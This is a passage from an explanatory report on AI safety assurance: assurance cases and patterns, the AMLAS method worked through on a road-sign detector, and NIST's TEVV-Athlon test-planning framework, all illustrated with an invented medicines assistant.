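        - Answer: The developers add frequency to both the comparison and the checking program, hold back any reply the program can't read, and repeat the test.
  - C4 (escalation): At most two answers in ten million state a dangerous dose because the assistant should have referred the user to a pharmacist.
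    - E4: Results for questions that pharmacists wrote about pregnancy, kidney disease and combinations of drugs.

The limits in C2, C3 and C4 add up to nine, which leaves one for outdated entries. With C5 in place, C1 follows deductively, because the total cannot exceed ten if these are the only causes and each stays within its limit. D1 rebuts S1, since a single outdated entry shows that the original list was incomplete. D2 undercuts E3, because the comparison would have given the same result whether or not the replies were wrong about frequency. Staff update the database only once a day, so C5 still allows for errors lasting several hours, and the medical director has to accept that openly.

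The fragment is still far from proving its main claim. Supporting limits this low would take millions of test questions for each report. All three reports could also be wrong at once if real users describe their medicines differently from the test questions.

### Patterns and templates for AI systems

A pattern is a reusable piece of argument with blanks for the details of a particular system. SCSC expects a pattern's author to state when it applies and what work remains after someone fills in the blanks. Assurance 2.0 has a similar idea called a theory, which *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes as a reusable template for part of a case.

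AI developers have few established patterns to borrow. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies and found recurring weaknesses. Authors often claim that a system is "no worse" than another without setting a threshold or showing that the other system was safe. Many don't state how recent, independent or reproducible their evidence is. At most a tenth of the studies link claims to monitoring after release.

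Their own framework sorts claims, arguments and evidence into types, so that an author who has chosen a claim can see what ought to support it. It has three types of claim, shown here with examples from the medicines assistant:

| Claim type | Example | Suitable argument | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion-based: safe outright, or compared with something else | The new version states no more dangerous doses than the old one | Comparative | Both versions' results on the same questions |
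| Constrained: safe within stated limits | The assistant is safe for drugs in its database | Demonstrative: layers of controls enforce the limits | Tests with drugs outside the database |
| Capability-limited: unable to do the harmful thing | The assistant cannot order prescriptions | Capability-oriented: its permissions prevent this | Inspection of the permissions |

The remaining argument types are risk-based (the estimated risk is below a threshold), causal (the developers found and removed the cause of a failure) and normative (the system follows a recognised standard). Evidence can come from tests, comparisons with other systems, risk models, expert judgement, mathematical proof, records of real use or studies of the model's internal workings. The types overlap, and Lee and colleagues intend authors to combine them.

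They also provide four complete patterns, for hazards found through testing, tasks with no agreed right answer, systems that keep changing, and systems that must meet set thresholds. They tried the second pattern on government tenders, where two officials normally score each bid, and replaced one official with OpenAI's GPT-4o. On 200 synthetic tenders, human pairs gave inconsistent scores 3.0% of the time on average and mixed pairs 2.8%, against a limit of 5%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the new arrangement is no worse and perhaps slightly better. But a gap of 0.2 percentage points on 200 cases is weak evidence of which arrangement is more consistent, and two reviewers can agree on a bad decision. The result supports a claim about consistency, but their main claim also covers safety and fairness.

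### Cases that update with the software

A case maintained by hand soon falls behind a model that changes every few weeks. If software can read the case, it can find the claims that a change affects. The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) gives tools a common format for this, and SCSC has mapped GSN onto it. A GSN assumption, for example, becomes a claim marked "assumed", so a program could list every unsupported statement in a case.

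Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* connects the assurance case to the automated pipeline that builds and releases the software. Each entry in the case contains a property, a description, a metric, a value, the conditions under which it holds and a link to the evidence. The link includes a digital fingerprint of the file the testers used, so nobody can mistake the result for one about a different version. When a component changes, the pipeline rechecks only the entries that depend on it.

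Zhao's example is a chatbot that looks up answers in 8,000 documents with a factual accuracy of 95%. Its developers add 2,000 documents that are 80% accurate, and the pipeline calculates a new average of 92%. Some weeks after release, automated checks on 1,000 live answers show that errors have risen from 2% to 5%. The safety policy requires an alert at 3% and a return to the previous version above 4%, so the pipeline does both without waiting for approval.

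This would save a lot of work, but the numbers need careful interpretation. The 92% describes the documents, and the answers could be less accurate if users mostly ask about the new documents. A sample of 1,000 is large enough to detect a rise to 5%, but it would almost never include the medicines assistant's one dangerous answer in a million. Zhao also accepts that simple metrics can't capture some properties, such as whether a model's values are acceptable, and proposes that the pipeline wait for a signed expert review of these.

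### Fairness and other properties

*Argument-based assurance cases*, guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office, applies assurance cases to fairness. One claim it sets out for such a case is that a system's target variable, which the model learns to predict, does not reflect structural bias or discrimination. The guidance is under review after a change in the law.

Suppose a hospital trains a model to identify patients who need extra care, using predicted medical costs as a stand-in for need. If one group has had trouble getting treatment, the hospital has spent less on them, and the model will rate them as healthier than they are. Testing the model against actual costs would not reveal the problem, because the model may predict costs very well. In the fairness case, somebody must justify using costs to measure need before anyone relies on the accuracy figures.

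ICO would support the claim with an argument about how the developers kept bias out of the target variable, and with documents recording what they did. This evidence about process would be stronger alongside a direct check, such as comparing the model's ratings with doctors' assessments for each group. ICO's robustness example has the same weakness. The evidence that the system is robust is that the developers trained it on adversarial examples (inputs designed to cause mistakes), which does not show that the training worked.

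### Common faults

SCSC warns about "evidence without argument", where a company hands over reports and leaves the reader to work out what they establish. A diagram can have the same fault. An author might place "a safety cage surrounds the drive belts" directly beneath "the press is acceptably safe" and omit the intermediate claim that the cage stops the machinery from trapping the operator's hands. Some authors also attach evidence to a claim as context, where it looks like background and readers may not challenge it.

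Copying a template into a setting it doesn't fit can cause problems. Lee and colleagues used agreement between reviewers because a tender has no correct score. If the medicines assistant's operator copied that pattern and measured how often the assistant agreed with a pharmacist, the case would look complete. But a dose can be right or wrong whether or not they agree, so the measure would miss every mistake they both made. Similarly, the template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks would be little use for a model that has the ability and relies on safeguards.

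Assumptions are easy to neglect because the notation doesn't require support for them. Adelard points out that an explicit assumption can mark a claim another party will deal with, but this only works if the other party knows about it. The assistant's operator may assume that the model's supplier tests each update on medical questions, while the supplier assumes that its customers do. The operator can avoid this by naming a person responsible for each assumption and recording what would make it false. For the assumption about notice, that person might check each morning that the model's version number matches the one in the case.

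## Assuring a machine learning component stage by stage

The assurance argument for a system with a machine learning component has to explain, among other things, why what the component learned should be trusted. Developers can collect evidence for this far more easily while they build the component than afterwards. York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) divides this work into six stages: scoping, requirements, data, model learning, verification and deployment. Each stage has a GSN pattern, which the team fills in with its own documents and results, and the six completed patterns together form the component's safety case. The stages run alongside development, and after a bad result the team may have to return to any earlier stage.

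Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with the road-sign detector from their self-driving car example. A video camera sends frames to the detector, which draws a box around each object and labels it, for example as a stop sign. Other software combines the results from many frames, and a decision component then controls the brakes. The example is hypothetical, so its figures are targets rather than measurements.

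### Scoping: what the car needs from the detector

In the first stage, the team starts with descriptions of the car, its surroundings and the detector's job, and with the safety requirements for the whole car, which the car's engineers get from hazard analysis. The team works out which of those requirements depend on the detector and writes them down without mentioning machine learning.

The car must stop at stop signs. Paterson and colleagues begin with the number of signs it may miss per 1,000 miles, which could come from the record of a careful and competent human driver. Dividing this by the number of stop signs along the way gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The camera captures each sign in many frames, so the team next works out in how many of them the detector must find the sign for the decision component to respond. The car's top speed and its braking on a bad road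 determine how far away this has to happen. The result is three safety requirements:

- SR1: The detector finds any stop sign on the car's planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres.
- SR2: The probability of reporting a stop sign that isn't there is below 1% in each frame.
- SR3: The detector places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

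SR2 is a safety requirement because another driver may hit a car that stops for no reason, and SR3 is one because a sign beside a motorway exit may apply only to cars taking the exit.

The stage produces this list of requirements and supports the claim that the detector satisfies them in the stated operating context. The argument rests on the explicit assumption that the car's engineers derived the requirements correctly. Evidence for that belongs in the safety case for the whole car.

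The detector's assurance case depends on the car's in other ways too. At 10 frames a second, SR2 would allow a false stop sign about every ten seconds. Braking each time would be dangerous, so the limit is acceptable only if the car's decision component waits for several detections before braking. If engineers later replaced that component with one that reacted to a single frame, the car would be dangerous even though the detector still satisfied all three requirements.

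Whether the car meets SR1 depends on how the detector's errors are spread across signs. Suppose the car passes 500 stop signs in 1,000 miles and may miss one. If one sign in 20 is so dirty that the detector never finds it, and the detector finds all the others in every frame, it scores about 95% over all frames, but the car misses 25 signs. The team therefore has to require 95% for each sign separately.

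### Safety, accuracy and reliability

A detector's accuracy is the share of its answers that are correct on a particular set of images. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) points out that reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is more dangerous than reading it as 30, though both errors lower accuracy equally.

Reliability is the probability that the detector does its specified job without failing over some period or number of uses. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) treats reliability as a separate quantitative claim and breaks the system's safety targets down into numerical requirements on components. A reliable detector can still be unsafe if its specification is wrong, for instance because it leaves out temporary signs at roadworks. If the car also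 looks up sign positions on a map, a detector may be safe enough without being reliable.

AMLAS deals only with safety, which depends on what the detector's errors do in one system and one setting.

### Turning safety requirements into measurable ones

A detector works with pixels and cannot directly measure 80 metres. So in the second stage the team uses the descriptions of the car and its surroundings to translate the safety requirements from scoping into requirements it can test on a model. These must cover at least performance and robustness, where robustness means how well the model performs on inputs that differ somewhat from its training data.

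Paterson and colleagues measure performance with mean average precision, a standard score for object detectors. Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector reports. A detector set to report signs on weaker evidence has higher recall and usually lower precision. Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall, and the "mean" is over the types of object, though here only stop signs count. A detection is correct only if its box closely matches the one a person drew. Testers measure the match by dividing the area where the two boxes overlap by the total area they cover. The score therefore reflects missed signs, false signs and wrong positions.

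The first machine learning requirement, MLR1, is a score of at least 0.90 for stop signs. The second, MLR2, requires the detector to keep this score across ranges of six conditions: rain, fog, the angle of glare, ambient light, damage to the sign, and obstruction of up to half of it. Domain experts set the ranges to match what the car is likely to encounter.

A detector could pass MLR1 and still fail SR1. Suppose it finds 92% of stop signs and never reports a false one. Its average precision is about 0.92, which is above the limit in MLR1, but it finds fewer signs than the 95% SR1 requires. For this sort of reason, Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure. The team has to catch such gaps when it validates the requirements, by having experts review them or by simulating a car whose detector only just meets them.

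The stage produces the machine learning requirements and the validation results, which together support the claim that the new requirements preserve the intent of the old ones. If the threshold turns out to be too low, the team rewrites it. If the analysis reveals a new way for the detector to fail, the car's engineers have to reassess the hazard.

### Specifying and collecting the data

Because the examples determine what the model learns, the third stage applies requirements to the data as well. The team derives them from MLR1 and MLR2 under four headings. These are the data requirements in the road-sign example, with what the imagined team does about each:

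| Property | Requirement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images resemble those from the car's camera, and every sign is one found on UK roads | The camera is different but comparable, with the same resolution. The images come from Germany, so the team removes signs that the UK doesn't use |
| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole stop sign, even if something hides part of it | The team trains the people who draw the boxes and checks a random sample |
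| Balance | There are equally many samples of each sign in the Highway Code | The team merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and drops surplus speed-limit signs |
| Completeness | Samples cover each viable combination of the conditions in MLR2 | Too few images show heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones |

A reviewer could still object that most roadside signs in the images are on the opposite side from where a British car would see them, because Germans drive on the right. Removing the foreign signs doesn't change that.

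Completeness is the hardest of the four to achieve. The ranges in MLR2 have three or four levels for each condition, which makes 1,728 combinations for the stop sign alone. Hawkins and colleagues count 16,856 in a similar example with 43 signs and only three conditions. They accept that full coverage is impossible for most practical systems, and ask the team to identify the gaps and explain why they don't matter.

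Labels need the same care. In one study that Hawkins and colleagues cite, three specialists labelled retinal images. When they settled disagreements through adjudication instead of a majority vote, the same model made 30% fewer errors.

The team divides the data into three sets. Developers train the model on the development data and check it on the internal test data, but never see the verification data. If they knew which images were in it, they could adjust the model until it got those images right without correcting the general fault. In an earlier version of the method, described in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, Picardi, Paterson and colleagues give the verification data to a separate assurance team, which looks for rare and difficult cases.

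The stage's outputs are the data requirements and their justification, the three data sets, a log of how the team produced them, and the results of checking them. These support the claim that the data are sufficient to develop and verify the model. When a check fails, as in the rain example, the team collects or creates more data, or justifies the shortfall.

### Training and choosing a model

In the fourth stage, developers use the development data to train models that might satisfy MLR1 and MLR2. Paterson and colleagues choose YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), an established object detector that other teams have used for driving. To save time and money, they start from a network already trained for an autonomous truck and assume that the two vehicles see similar scenes. Training involves chance, so they produce many slightly different candidate models and test them all on the internal test data.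 If several pass, they choose among them by comparing how often each misses a sign with how often it reports a false one.

Developers record each decision and the reason for it in a development log. The log and the internal test results support the claim that development was sufficient, meaning that the model meets its requirements on data not used to train it and that the developers had good reasons for their choice of model type, settings and training method.

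If no candidate passes, the team goes back to the data or the requirements. A learned model has no faulty line of code to find, so the team looks for a pattern in the failures. For example, if most of the misread images show bright sunlight, they can collect more images with bright sunlight.

### Testing on data the developers have not seen

In the fifth stage, the assurance team tests the chosen model on the verification data against each machine learning requirement. In the example, these data include extra images from the extremes of each range. They also include combinations of conditions that trouble human drivers or earlier self-driving cars, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. Where no such photographs exist, the team creates them by altering ordinary ones.

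Fog is a particular problem for the car's camera, so Paterson and colleagues also look for the amount of fog at which the detector fails. A tool called DeepCert adds artificial fog to the images in steps. In their illustrative graph, the score falls below 0.90 once the fog level passes 0.5 on DeepCert's own scale. The detector is robust enough if the car will never meet fog that thick, but somebody still has to show what 0.5 means in metres of visibility.

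DeepCert can also prove mathematically that a model won't misclassify any image in the verification set as long as the fog stays below a given level, but the proof covers only those images. Such methods are also currently too slow for many of the large networks that industry uses, so most of the evidence comes from tests.

The results support the claim that the model satisfies each requirement. The argument also relies on claims that the testers were independent of the developers and that the data and test equipment were suitable. The results don't give the failure rate on the road, because the team deliberately included more hard cases than ordinary driving would contain. Estimating that rate would require a separate sample that resembled ordinary driving.

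If the model fails under particular conditions, the team may change the robustness requirements, collect more data and train again. The team will probably also need new verification images for the next attempt, at least if the developers have learned which of the old ones the model got wrong.

### Installing the model in the car

The sixth stage checks that the safety requirements still hold once the detector is in the car. The team starts with the verified model, the descriptions from the first stage and the specification of the car's computer. It lists all its assumptions about hardware, sensors, software libraries and the inputs the detector will receive, then checks them against the real car.

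In the example, developers built the model with the TensorFlow software library, but the car's smaller computer needs TensorFlow Lite, which stores the model's numbers less precisely and can make its answers worse. The team therefore repeats the verification tests on the car's own hardware to see whether SR1, SR2 and SR3 still hold. The assumptions log and the integration test results support the claim that the detector still meets its safety requirements after installation. The argument also needs a plan for monitoring after release, and every update goes through this stage again.

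Problems found in use can send the team back to scoping. Paterson and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose use revealed a hazard the designers had missed. The system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue on its map. The team had to reconsider its hazard analysis because such a result would have passed a test that checked only the diagnosis.

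### What teams have learned from using it

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) give the most detailed application of AMLAS in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They believe it was the first complete use of AMLAS by people who hadn't invented it. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When its radar detects something on a collision course, a learned component decides whether a camera image shows a pedestrian. The operating context is very simple, a straightforward rural road in clear daylight with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, but the safety case still needed 34 documents, data sets and other items.

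The team kept all images of children out of the development and internal test data and used them only for verification. On the verification data the detector found children well, but its false detections were about twice the limit. Adding a filter that rejects images unlike the training data solved this at a price:

| Result on the verification data | Limit | Detector alone | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
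| False detections per 100 images, within 80 m | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets all its requirements, but as the third requirement is written, the filter takes the component over the limit. Their breakdown by type of pedestrian also shows that more than nine in ten of the misses added by the filter were of men. In about 67,600 images of men, misses rose from 54 to 2,600, while in roughly as many images of women they rose from 74 to 87. The miss rate for men was still under 7%, but a reviewer would want to know why the filter rejected so many of them. The trade-off may be right for this car, since a driver can brake for a pedestrian the system misses but can do little if the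 car brakes suddenly for no reason. That reasoning comes from the hazard analysis and couldn't have come from the detection scores alone.

Tests of the whole braking system showed the limits of a claim about one component. In all 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian, the detector recognised the person in the first possible frame. The car still hit two pedestrians, who had started only 15 and 20 metres away. In the 20-metre case, the car braked but hardly slowed down.

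Borg and colleagues also found that a simulator is a poor source of non-pedestrian examples, because objects appear on the road only if somebody scripts them. The team had to spend time learning how to interpret its own measurements. For example, detecting a distant child counted as a false detection if the bounding box fit badly, even though braking would have been correct. The industrial partners were very reluctant to attach their names to anything that might suggest liability.

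Researchers have also used AMLAS in work on sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A machine learning system was meant to recommend doses of drugs that raise blood pressure, where sudden changes in dose can harm the patient. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original model recommended a sudden change in 35% of cases, against 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The developers then penalised such changes during training and gave the model information about the previous dose, which cut the figure to 8%, still more than twice the clinicians' rate. Paterson and colleagues report that scoping and requirements were the difficult stages in a related sepsis project, and that clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to define unsafe treatment together.

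A third application is a satellite that looks for wildfires. Its requirements include finding 95% of active fires in its images and informing the emergency services within three hours of a fire starting. No model could guarantee the three-hour limit by itself, because the satellite has to be overhead. Craft Prospect, a space company, used the method on a simulated version of such a mission, according to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*.

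### Limits of the method

AMLAS is mainly for models that finish learning before release and are trained by supervised learning, in which people label each example with the right answer. Parts of it can help with other methods, such as the reinforcement learning used for the sepsis systems, but its authors say it needs more work for such uses. They also say it is primarily about traditional components, such as image classifiers, rather than generative models, such as language models.

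Some questions remain open even for road signs. Paterson and colleagues ask how to define precise measures for safety requirements, how to justify the data requirements on safety grounds, and how to keep the evidence valid throughout a system's life. They say the published applications are some evidence that teams can use the method, but this doesn't show that the method makes components safer. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) still see gaps between the assurance of AI-based autonomous systems and that of conventional safety-critical systems.

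### A language model bought from a supplier

Habli and colleagues use AMLAS for models trained for one purpose. For general-purpose models, they propose a separate argument about what the model can do and which controls limit it. However, they suggest that the purpose-specific argument could cover a general-purpose model that looks up information for a particular task. The invented medicines assistant does this when it retrieves a drug's entry and writes a reply, so its operator could try to follow AMLAS, with the supplier's model as the component.

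An operator can do all of the scoping for a model that a supplier built. The operator knows its users and hazards, and can decide what it needs from the model without knowing how it was built.

The requirements stage applies only in part to a system that writes replies. A question can have many correct replies, whereas a road sign has one correct label, and a reply can mislead by leaving something out. The operator can specify only a narrow part of the task, for example that the dose in the reply must match the dose in the entry. It can also choose conditions under which the system must be robust, such as misspelt drug names, missing ages, or two medicines in one question. There is no agreed list of these conditions, unlike the levels of rain and fog, and the operator is bound to miss some of the ways people ask questions.

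Assurance mostly fails at the data stage, because the operator can check its own database and test questions for relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness, but not the text the supplier used for training. It can't find out whether that text was full of outdated advice about a drug, or whether it included the test questions. A model might do well on questions from a published pharmacy exam because the answers were in its training text.

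The assistant's operator can't complete the model learning stage either, because the supplier chose between the candidate models and holds the development log. The road-sign team also reused a network, from a truck, but it could argue that trucks and cars drive on similar roads. The operator doesn't know enough about its model's training data to make a similar argument. It can keep a log of its own choices, such as the instructions it gives the model and the way it retrieves entries. If it trains the model further on its own examples, it can apply both stages to that extra training, but not to what the model had already learned.

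Verification by testing carries over well. Pharmacists who don't work on the assistant can write new questions, mostly difficult ones. They can add spelling mistakes a few at a time until the assistant retrieves the wrong drug, much as DeepCert adds fog. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, however, the supplier receives every hidden question, so the contract should forbid it from training on them. Mathematical proof is impossible without access to the inside of the model, and current language models are far too large for it anyway.

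The deployment stage also applies, and the list of assumptions matters more because the supplier can change the model. After an update, the operator can repeat its tests, but it has no data or log from which to work out where new errors are likely.

The operator has to fill the two gaps in the middle of the argument with evidence from the supplier, assumptions, or more testing from outside. It can also set looser requirements for the model, which Hawkins and colleagues allow when conventional parts of the system provide a backup. The assistant's checking program provides such a backup for doses that differ from the database. It does not catch a reply that states the correct dose to somebody who should have gone to a pharmacist, so for that hazard the operator still depends on the model and on its own tests.

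## Planning the tests with published frameworks and standards

The operator of the medicines assistant cannot inspect the model it bought, so its choice of tests matters a lot. A test plan records that choice before anyone sees the results. If the operator chose afterwards, it would be tempted to keep the tests the assistant had passed and dismiss the others. A team can take the structure of its plan from a published framework, and a customer or regulator may expect the team to follow a standard.

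### What goes into a test plan

A plan usually has five parts: objectives, things to measure, methods, acceptance criteria and reporting.

Test objectives come from the decisions somebody has to make. The assistant's medical director has to decide whether to release it, and later whether to accept each new version of the model. An objective like "find out whether the assistant refers pregnant women to a pharmacist when it should" would help her make these decisions, unlike "test the assistant thoroughly."

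The team then turns each objective into something it can measure. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a standard, gives an example of a measurement that doesn't match its objective. An organisation wants to know whether its AI system is secure, but tests only the model. The findings leave out the infrastructure around the model, so they don't show whether the system is secure. The medicines assistant's operator would make the same mistake if it measured the doses the model writes and ignored the program that checks them. NIST also expects that TEVV may never fully settle some objectives, such as heavily debated questions of ethics.

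The right method depends on what the team is measuring. A program can compare a dose with a database entry, but the team has to watch or ask readers to find out whether they understand the dose. NIST suggests that an evaluation might begin with interviews about what users need and then benchmark the system against those needs. For the assistant, interviews might reveal that many parents measure medicine with a kitchen spoon, which a team could easily overlook if it wrote the test questions without talking to them.

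An acceptance criterion defines which results are good enough, and should also specify what happens if the system falls short. Suppose the operator allows at most one wrong answer in a test of 1,000 questions, and the assistant's true error rate is two in 1,000. The assistant still has about a 41% chance of passing. If the operator responds to each failure by retesting with 1,000 new questions, the chance of passing at least once in three attempts is about 79%, even though the assistant hasn't changed. The plan therefore has to limit the number of attempts or require a change to the assistant before each retest.

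NIST wants evaluators to report what they could and could not measure, how accurate and general the results are, which conditions affected the results, and why they made their choices. They should also explain how far the results will still apply as time passes and conditions change. For the medicines assistant, that means naming the versions tested and treating the results as out of date once the supplier replaces the model.

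### The four stages of TEVV-Athlon

NIST published its most detailed method for building a test plan, the TEVV-Athlon Framework, as a draft on August 7, 2026. NIST intends it for everything from statistical models to language models and agents. An organisation uses the framework to design its own assessment, which NIST calls a TEVV-Athlon. In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, Marks (2026), a technology risk consultant, was struck that the framework has no standard list of tests that every AI system must pass. He had seen many organisations become good at showing that they had completed an assessment without showing that they had assessed the right risk.

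The framework has four stages, called "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate". An organisation first arranges the evaluation around its objectives. It then decides what to measure and how, takes the measurements, and works out what the results mean for the decision it has to make.

The assessment is made up of Blocks, Events and Tools. People test the system through Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks. The Blocks relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. The medicines assistant's operator could treat a Block as one thing it needs to know, an Event as an occasion for collecting data, and a Tool as a way to record or mark what happened.

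In the first stage, the operator might set two objectives: to decide whether the assistant is fit for release, and to notice if an update makes it worse. In the second stage, it could construct this invented plan:

| Block | Event | Tool | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the right database entry | The assistant answers questions generated from the database, with misspelt drug names | A program checks which entry the assistant used | At most four dangerous answers in ten million |
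| Stating the entry correctly | The same questions | A program compares the amount and frequency with the entry | At most three dangerous answers in ten million |
| Referring people to a pharmacist | Pharmacists spend two weeks trying to get dangerous answers | Two other pharmacists mark the answers | The operator removes the cause of every dangerous answer before release |
| Readers' understanding | 200 members of the public ask about an invented illness | An interviewer asks what they would take, and when | The operator rewrites any reply that would lead someone to take a dangerous dose, and repeats the exercise |
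| Effect of an update | The old and new models answer the same questions | A program finds the differences and a pharmacist reviews them | The new model gives no dangerous answer that the old one avoided |

The numerical limits come from the assistant's assurance case, which allows ten dangerous answers in ten million and divides them among the possible causes. Generated questions make it practical to check limits this low. Each question comes from a known entry, so the program can mark millions of answers without a pharmacist. But generated questions may not resemble what worried people type, and the pharmacists are more likely to think of unusual questions. Like the road-sign team's hard cases, the pharmacists' questions can't give the failure rate in ordinary use. The case allows two dangerous answers in ten million for failures to refer people to a pharmacist. To support that limit, the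 operator would need another Event with ordinary questions.

The interviews with 200 people can't establish how often rare mistakes occur either. They are meant to find confusing wording, such as "two tablets, four hours apart", which someone might read as permission to keep taking tablets all day. An automated comparison with the database would miss this problem if the entry used the same words.

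In the third stage, testers carry out the plan and record any departure from it. If the supplier changes the model halfway through, for example, the testers have to start again or report separate results for each version, because combined results would not accurately describe either one.

The last stage takes more judgement. Suppose the assistant passes every automated test, but the pharmacists ask it 3,000 questions and get three dangerous answers, all about breastfeeding. Good results elsewhere, such as on misspelt names, should not offset these failures, even though the framework's name suggests a decathlon, in which strong events make up for weak ones. The operator could send all questions about breastfeeding to a pharmacist, revise the description of the assistant's use, and test whether the assistant now recognises such questions. The operator should also find out why its generated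 questions missed the problem. Perhaps the database has no separate field for breastfeeding, in which case generating more questions from it would not have helped.

### What the framework leaves to the organisation

Marks highlights the draft's discussion of Goodhart's Law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. NIST warns that a system tuned to do well on a benchmark may do no better in the real world. For example, the assistant's developers could add every misspelling in the test set to a list of corrections. NIST recommends using several complementary methods, including real-world testing. The operator can also reduce the problem by hiding some questions from the developers, as AMLAS does with verification data, and replacing those questions regularly.

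Before relying on an evaluation, Marks would want to know what the organisation was trying to learn, why it chose those measurements, which assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what it didn't test. He would ask the same questions about a vendor's report. The assistant's model may have excellent scores on medical exams, but the supplier's customers also need to know how it behaves when it is given a database entry and the user forgets to mention the patient's age.

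The framework lets an organisation set its own objectives, so the organisation can set easy ones, a weakness Marks doesn't discuss. If the assistant's operator made "users are satisfied with the answers" its only safety objective, it could complete all four stages carefully and learn nothing about wrong doses. The assurance case provides some protection, because the hazard log lists what the plan has to cover and a reviewer can look for hazards that have no Block. A company that uses the framework without a hazard analysis doesn't have that protection.

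Comments on the draft closed on October 6, 2026. In late November, NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation* page listed no revised version among its news, so the August text was still the one to use. NIST has also been drafting guidance on particular methods. It invited comments until March 31, 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which covers testing language models with automated benchmarks. On November 24 it asked for comments on another draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring how much a system adds to what people can do. "SI" stands for superintelligence. An executive order in September directed federal agencies to use "SI" in place of "AI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). NIST's subject hasn't changed, but anyone searching for its recent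 work has to try both terms.

### The zero draft and its critics

TEVV-Athlon is guidance that an organisation can use as it likes. NIST is also preparing a text on TEVV that could become an international standard, which customers could then write into contracts. NIST calls this a "zero draft", a thorough proposal that it writes with public input and gives to a standards body as a starting point. The *Outline*, published in 2025, is an early step towards this draft. NIST plans to submit the finished text to INCITS/AI, the American committee that takes part in the joint AI work of ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations. If ISO and IEC adopt the project, they can rewrite the text, and NIST will have no more say than an ordinary contributor.

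NIST's proposed standard would define terms, describe the limits of each kind of evaluation and explain how an organisation should set objectives and choose methods. NIST left individual methods to an appendix because it thinks the field is changing too fast to standardise them. It also acknowledges that formal proof is generally not feasible for large models, that many findings will be probabilities, and that evaluators often can't break an AI system into parts and test them separately and then together.

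The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit supported by AI companies, objected that general-purpose models need their own guidance. It contrasted them with a program that looks for pneumonia in X-rays, which takes one kind of image and gives one kind of answer. That program's developers can list what it should do and how it might fail. Developers of an advanced general-purpose model can't make that list in advance because they don't yet know everything the model can do. The Forum wanted an appendix that draws on developers' existing methods, such as detailed analysis of how an attacker might use the model.

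The medicines assistant falls between these examples. Its model is general-purpose, but its operator uses it for one task and can list the ways that task might go wrong. The same comment also asks for separate evaluation methods for models and systems. A system adds safeguards that change how the model behaves, and some risks can be measured only once somebody has built an application. The supplier would mostly use the proposed appendix, while the operator would need the guidance on systems.

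The Frontier Model Forum also wanted the standard to cover marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. This measure makes sense for a model that repeats information found in any library. It works less well when many companies release similar models, because each can point to the others and argue that its own adds almost nothing, while the total risk keeps rising. A plan that uses marginal risk should therefore state what baseline it uses and how old that baseline is.

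Hugging Face (2025), which hosts more than 2 million public models, thought NIST had treated TEVV as if it were the whole of AI evaluation. It listed other approaches, including benchmarks that compare models, open-ended searches for unexpected behaviour and studies of systems in real use. It based this view partly on *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025), a survey that describes TEVV as one of several research traditions, one that uses methods from formal software verification. Researchers in this tradition seek guarantees about worst-case or average performance, which require a deep understanding of how the system works. People often lack that understanding of general-purpose models, and the survey found TEVV to be among the least common traditions at recent AI venues.

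This disagreement is partly about terminology. NIST defines evaluation broadly enough to include interviews, and its proposed appendix would cover methods used on systems already in operation, so most of what Hugging Face listed would fit. But the wording could matter in practice, because a team that hears "verification and validation" may think only of checking requirements and miss dangers that no requirement covers. Hugging Face also asked for more on whether tests measure what they are supposed to, for rules on retiring benchmarks that have become too easy, and for systematic audits to find test questions that have leaked into training data.

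Business groups asked for more detail. TechNet (2025), which represents technology companies, wanted adversarial testing moved from the appendix to the main text and treated as essential for high-risk systems. In adversarial testing, people deliberately try to make a system fail. TechNet suggested that a learning program could choose the test conditions and get better at defeating the system as the system improved. It also wanted testers and defenders to work together, so that each weakness found is fixed and the fix is checked. Richards (2025), in *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*, made nearly the same requests for the US Chamber of Commerce, including guidance on agents and on where models come from.

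Adversarial testing belongs in the main text. In the assistant's plan, the pharmacists' two weeks of testing are the best chance of finding a cause of harm that nobody had thought of. TechNet complains that the outline doesn't explicitly recommend or encourage continuous monitoring after release. This complaint is weaker, because NIST writes that plans may need continuous evaluation or regular re-evaluation. TechNet and NIST disagree about whether the standard should make this optional.

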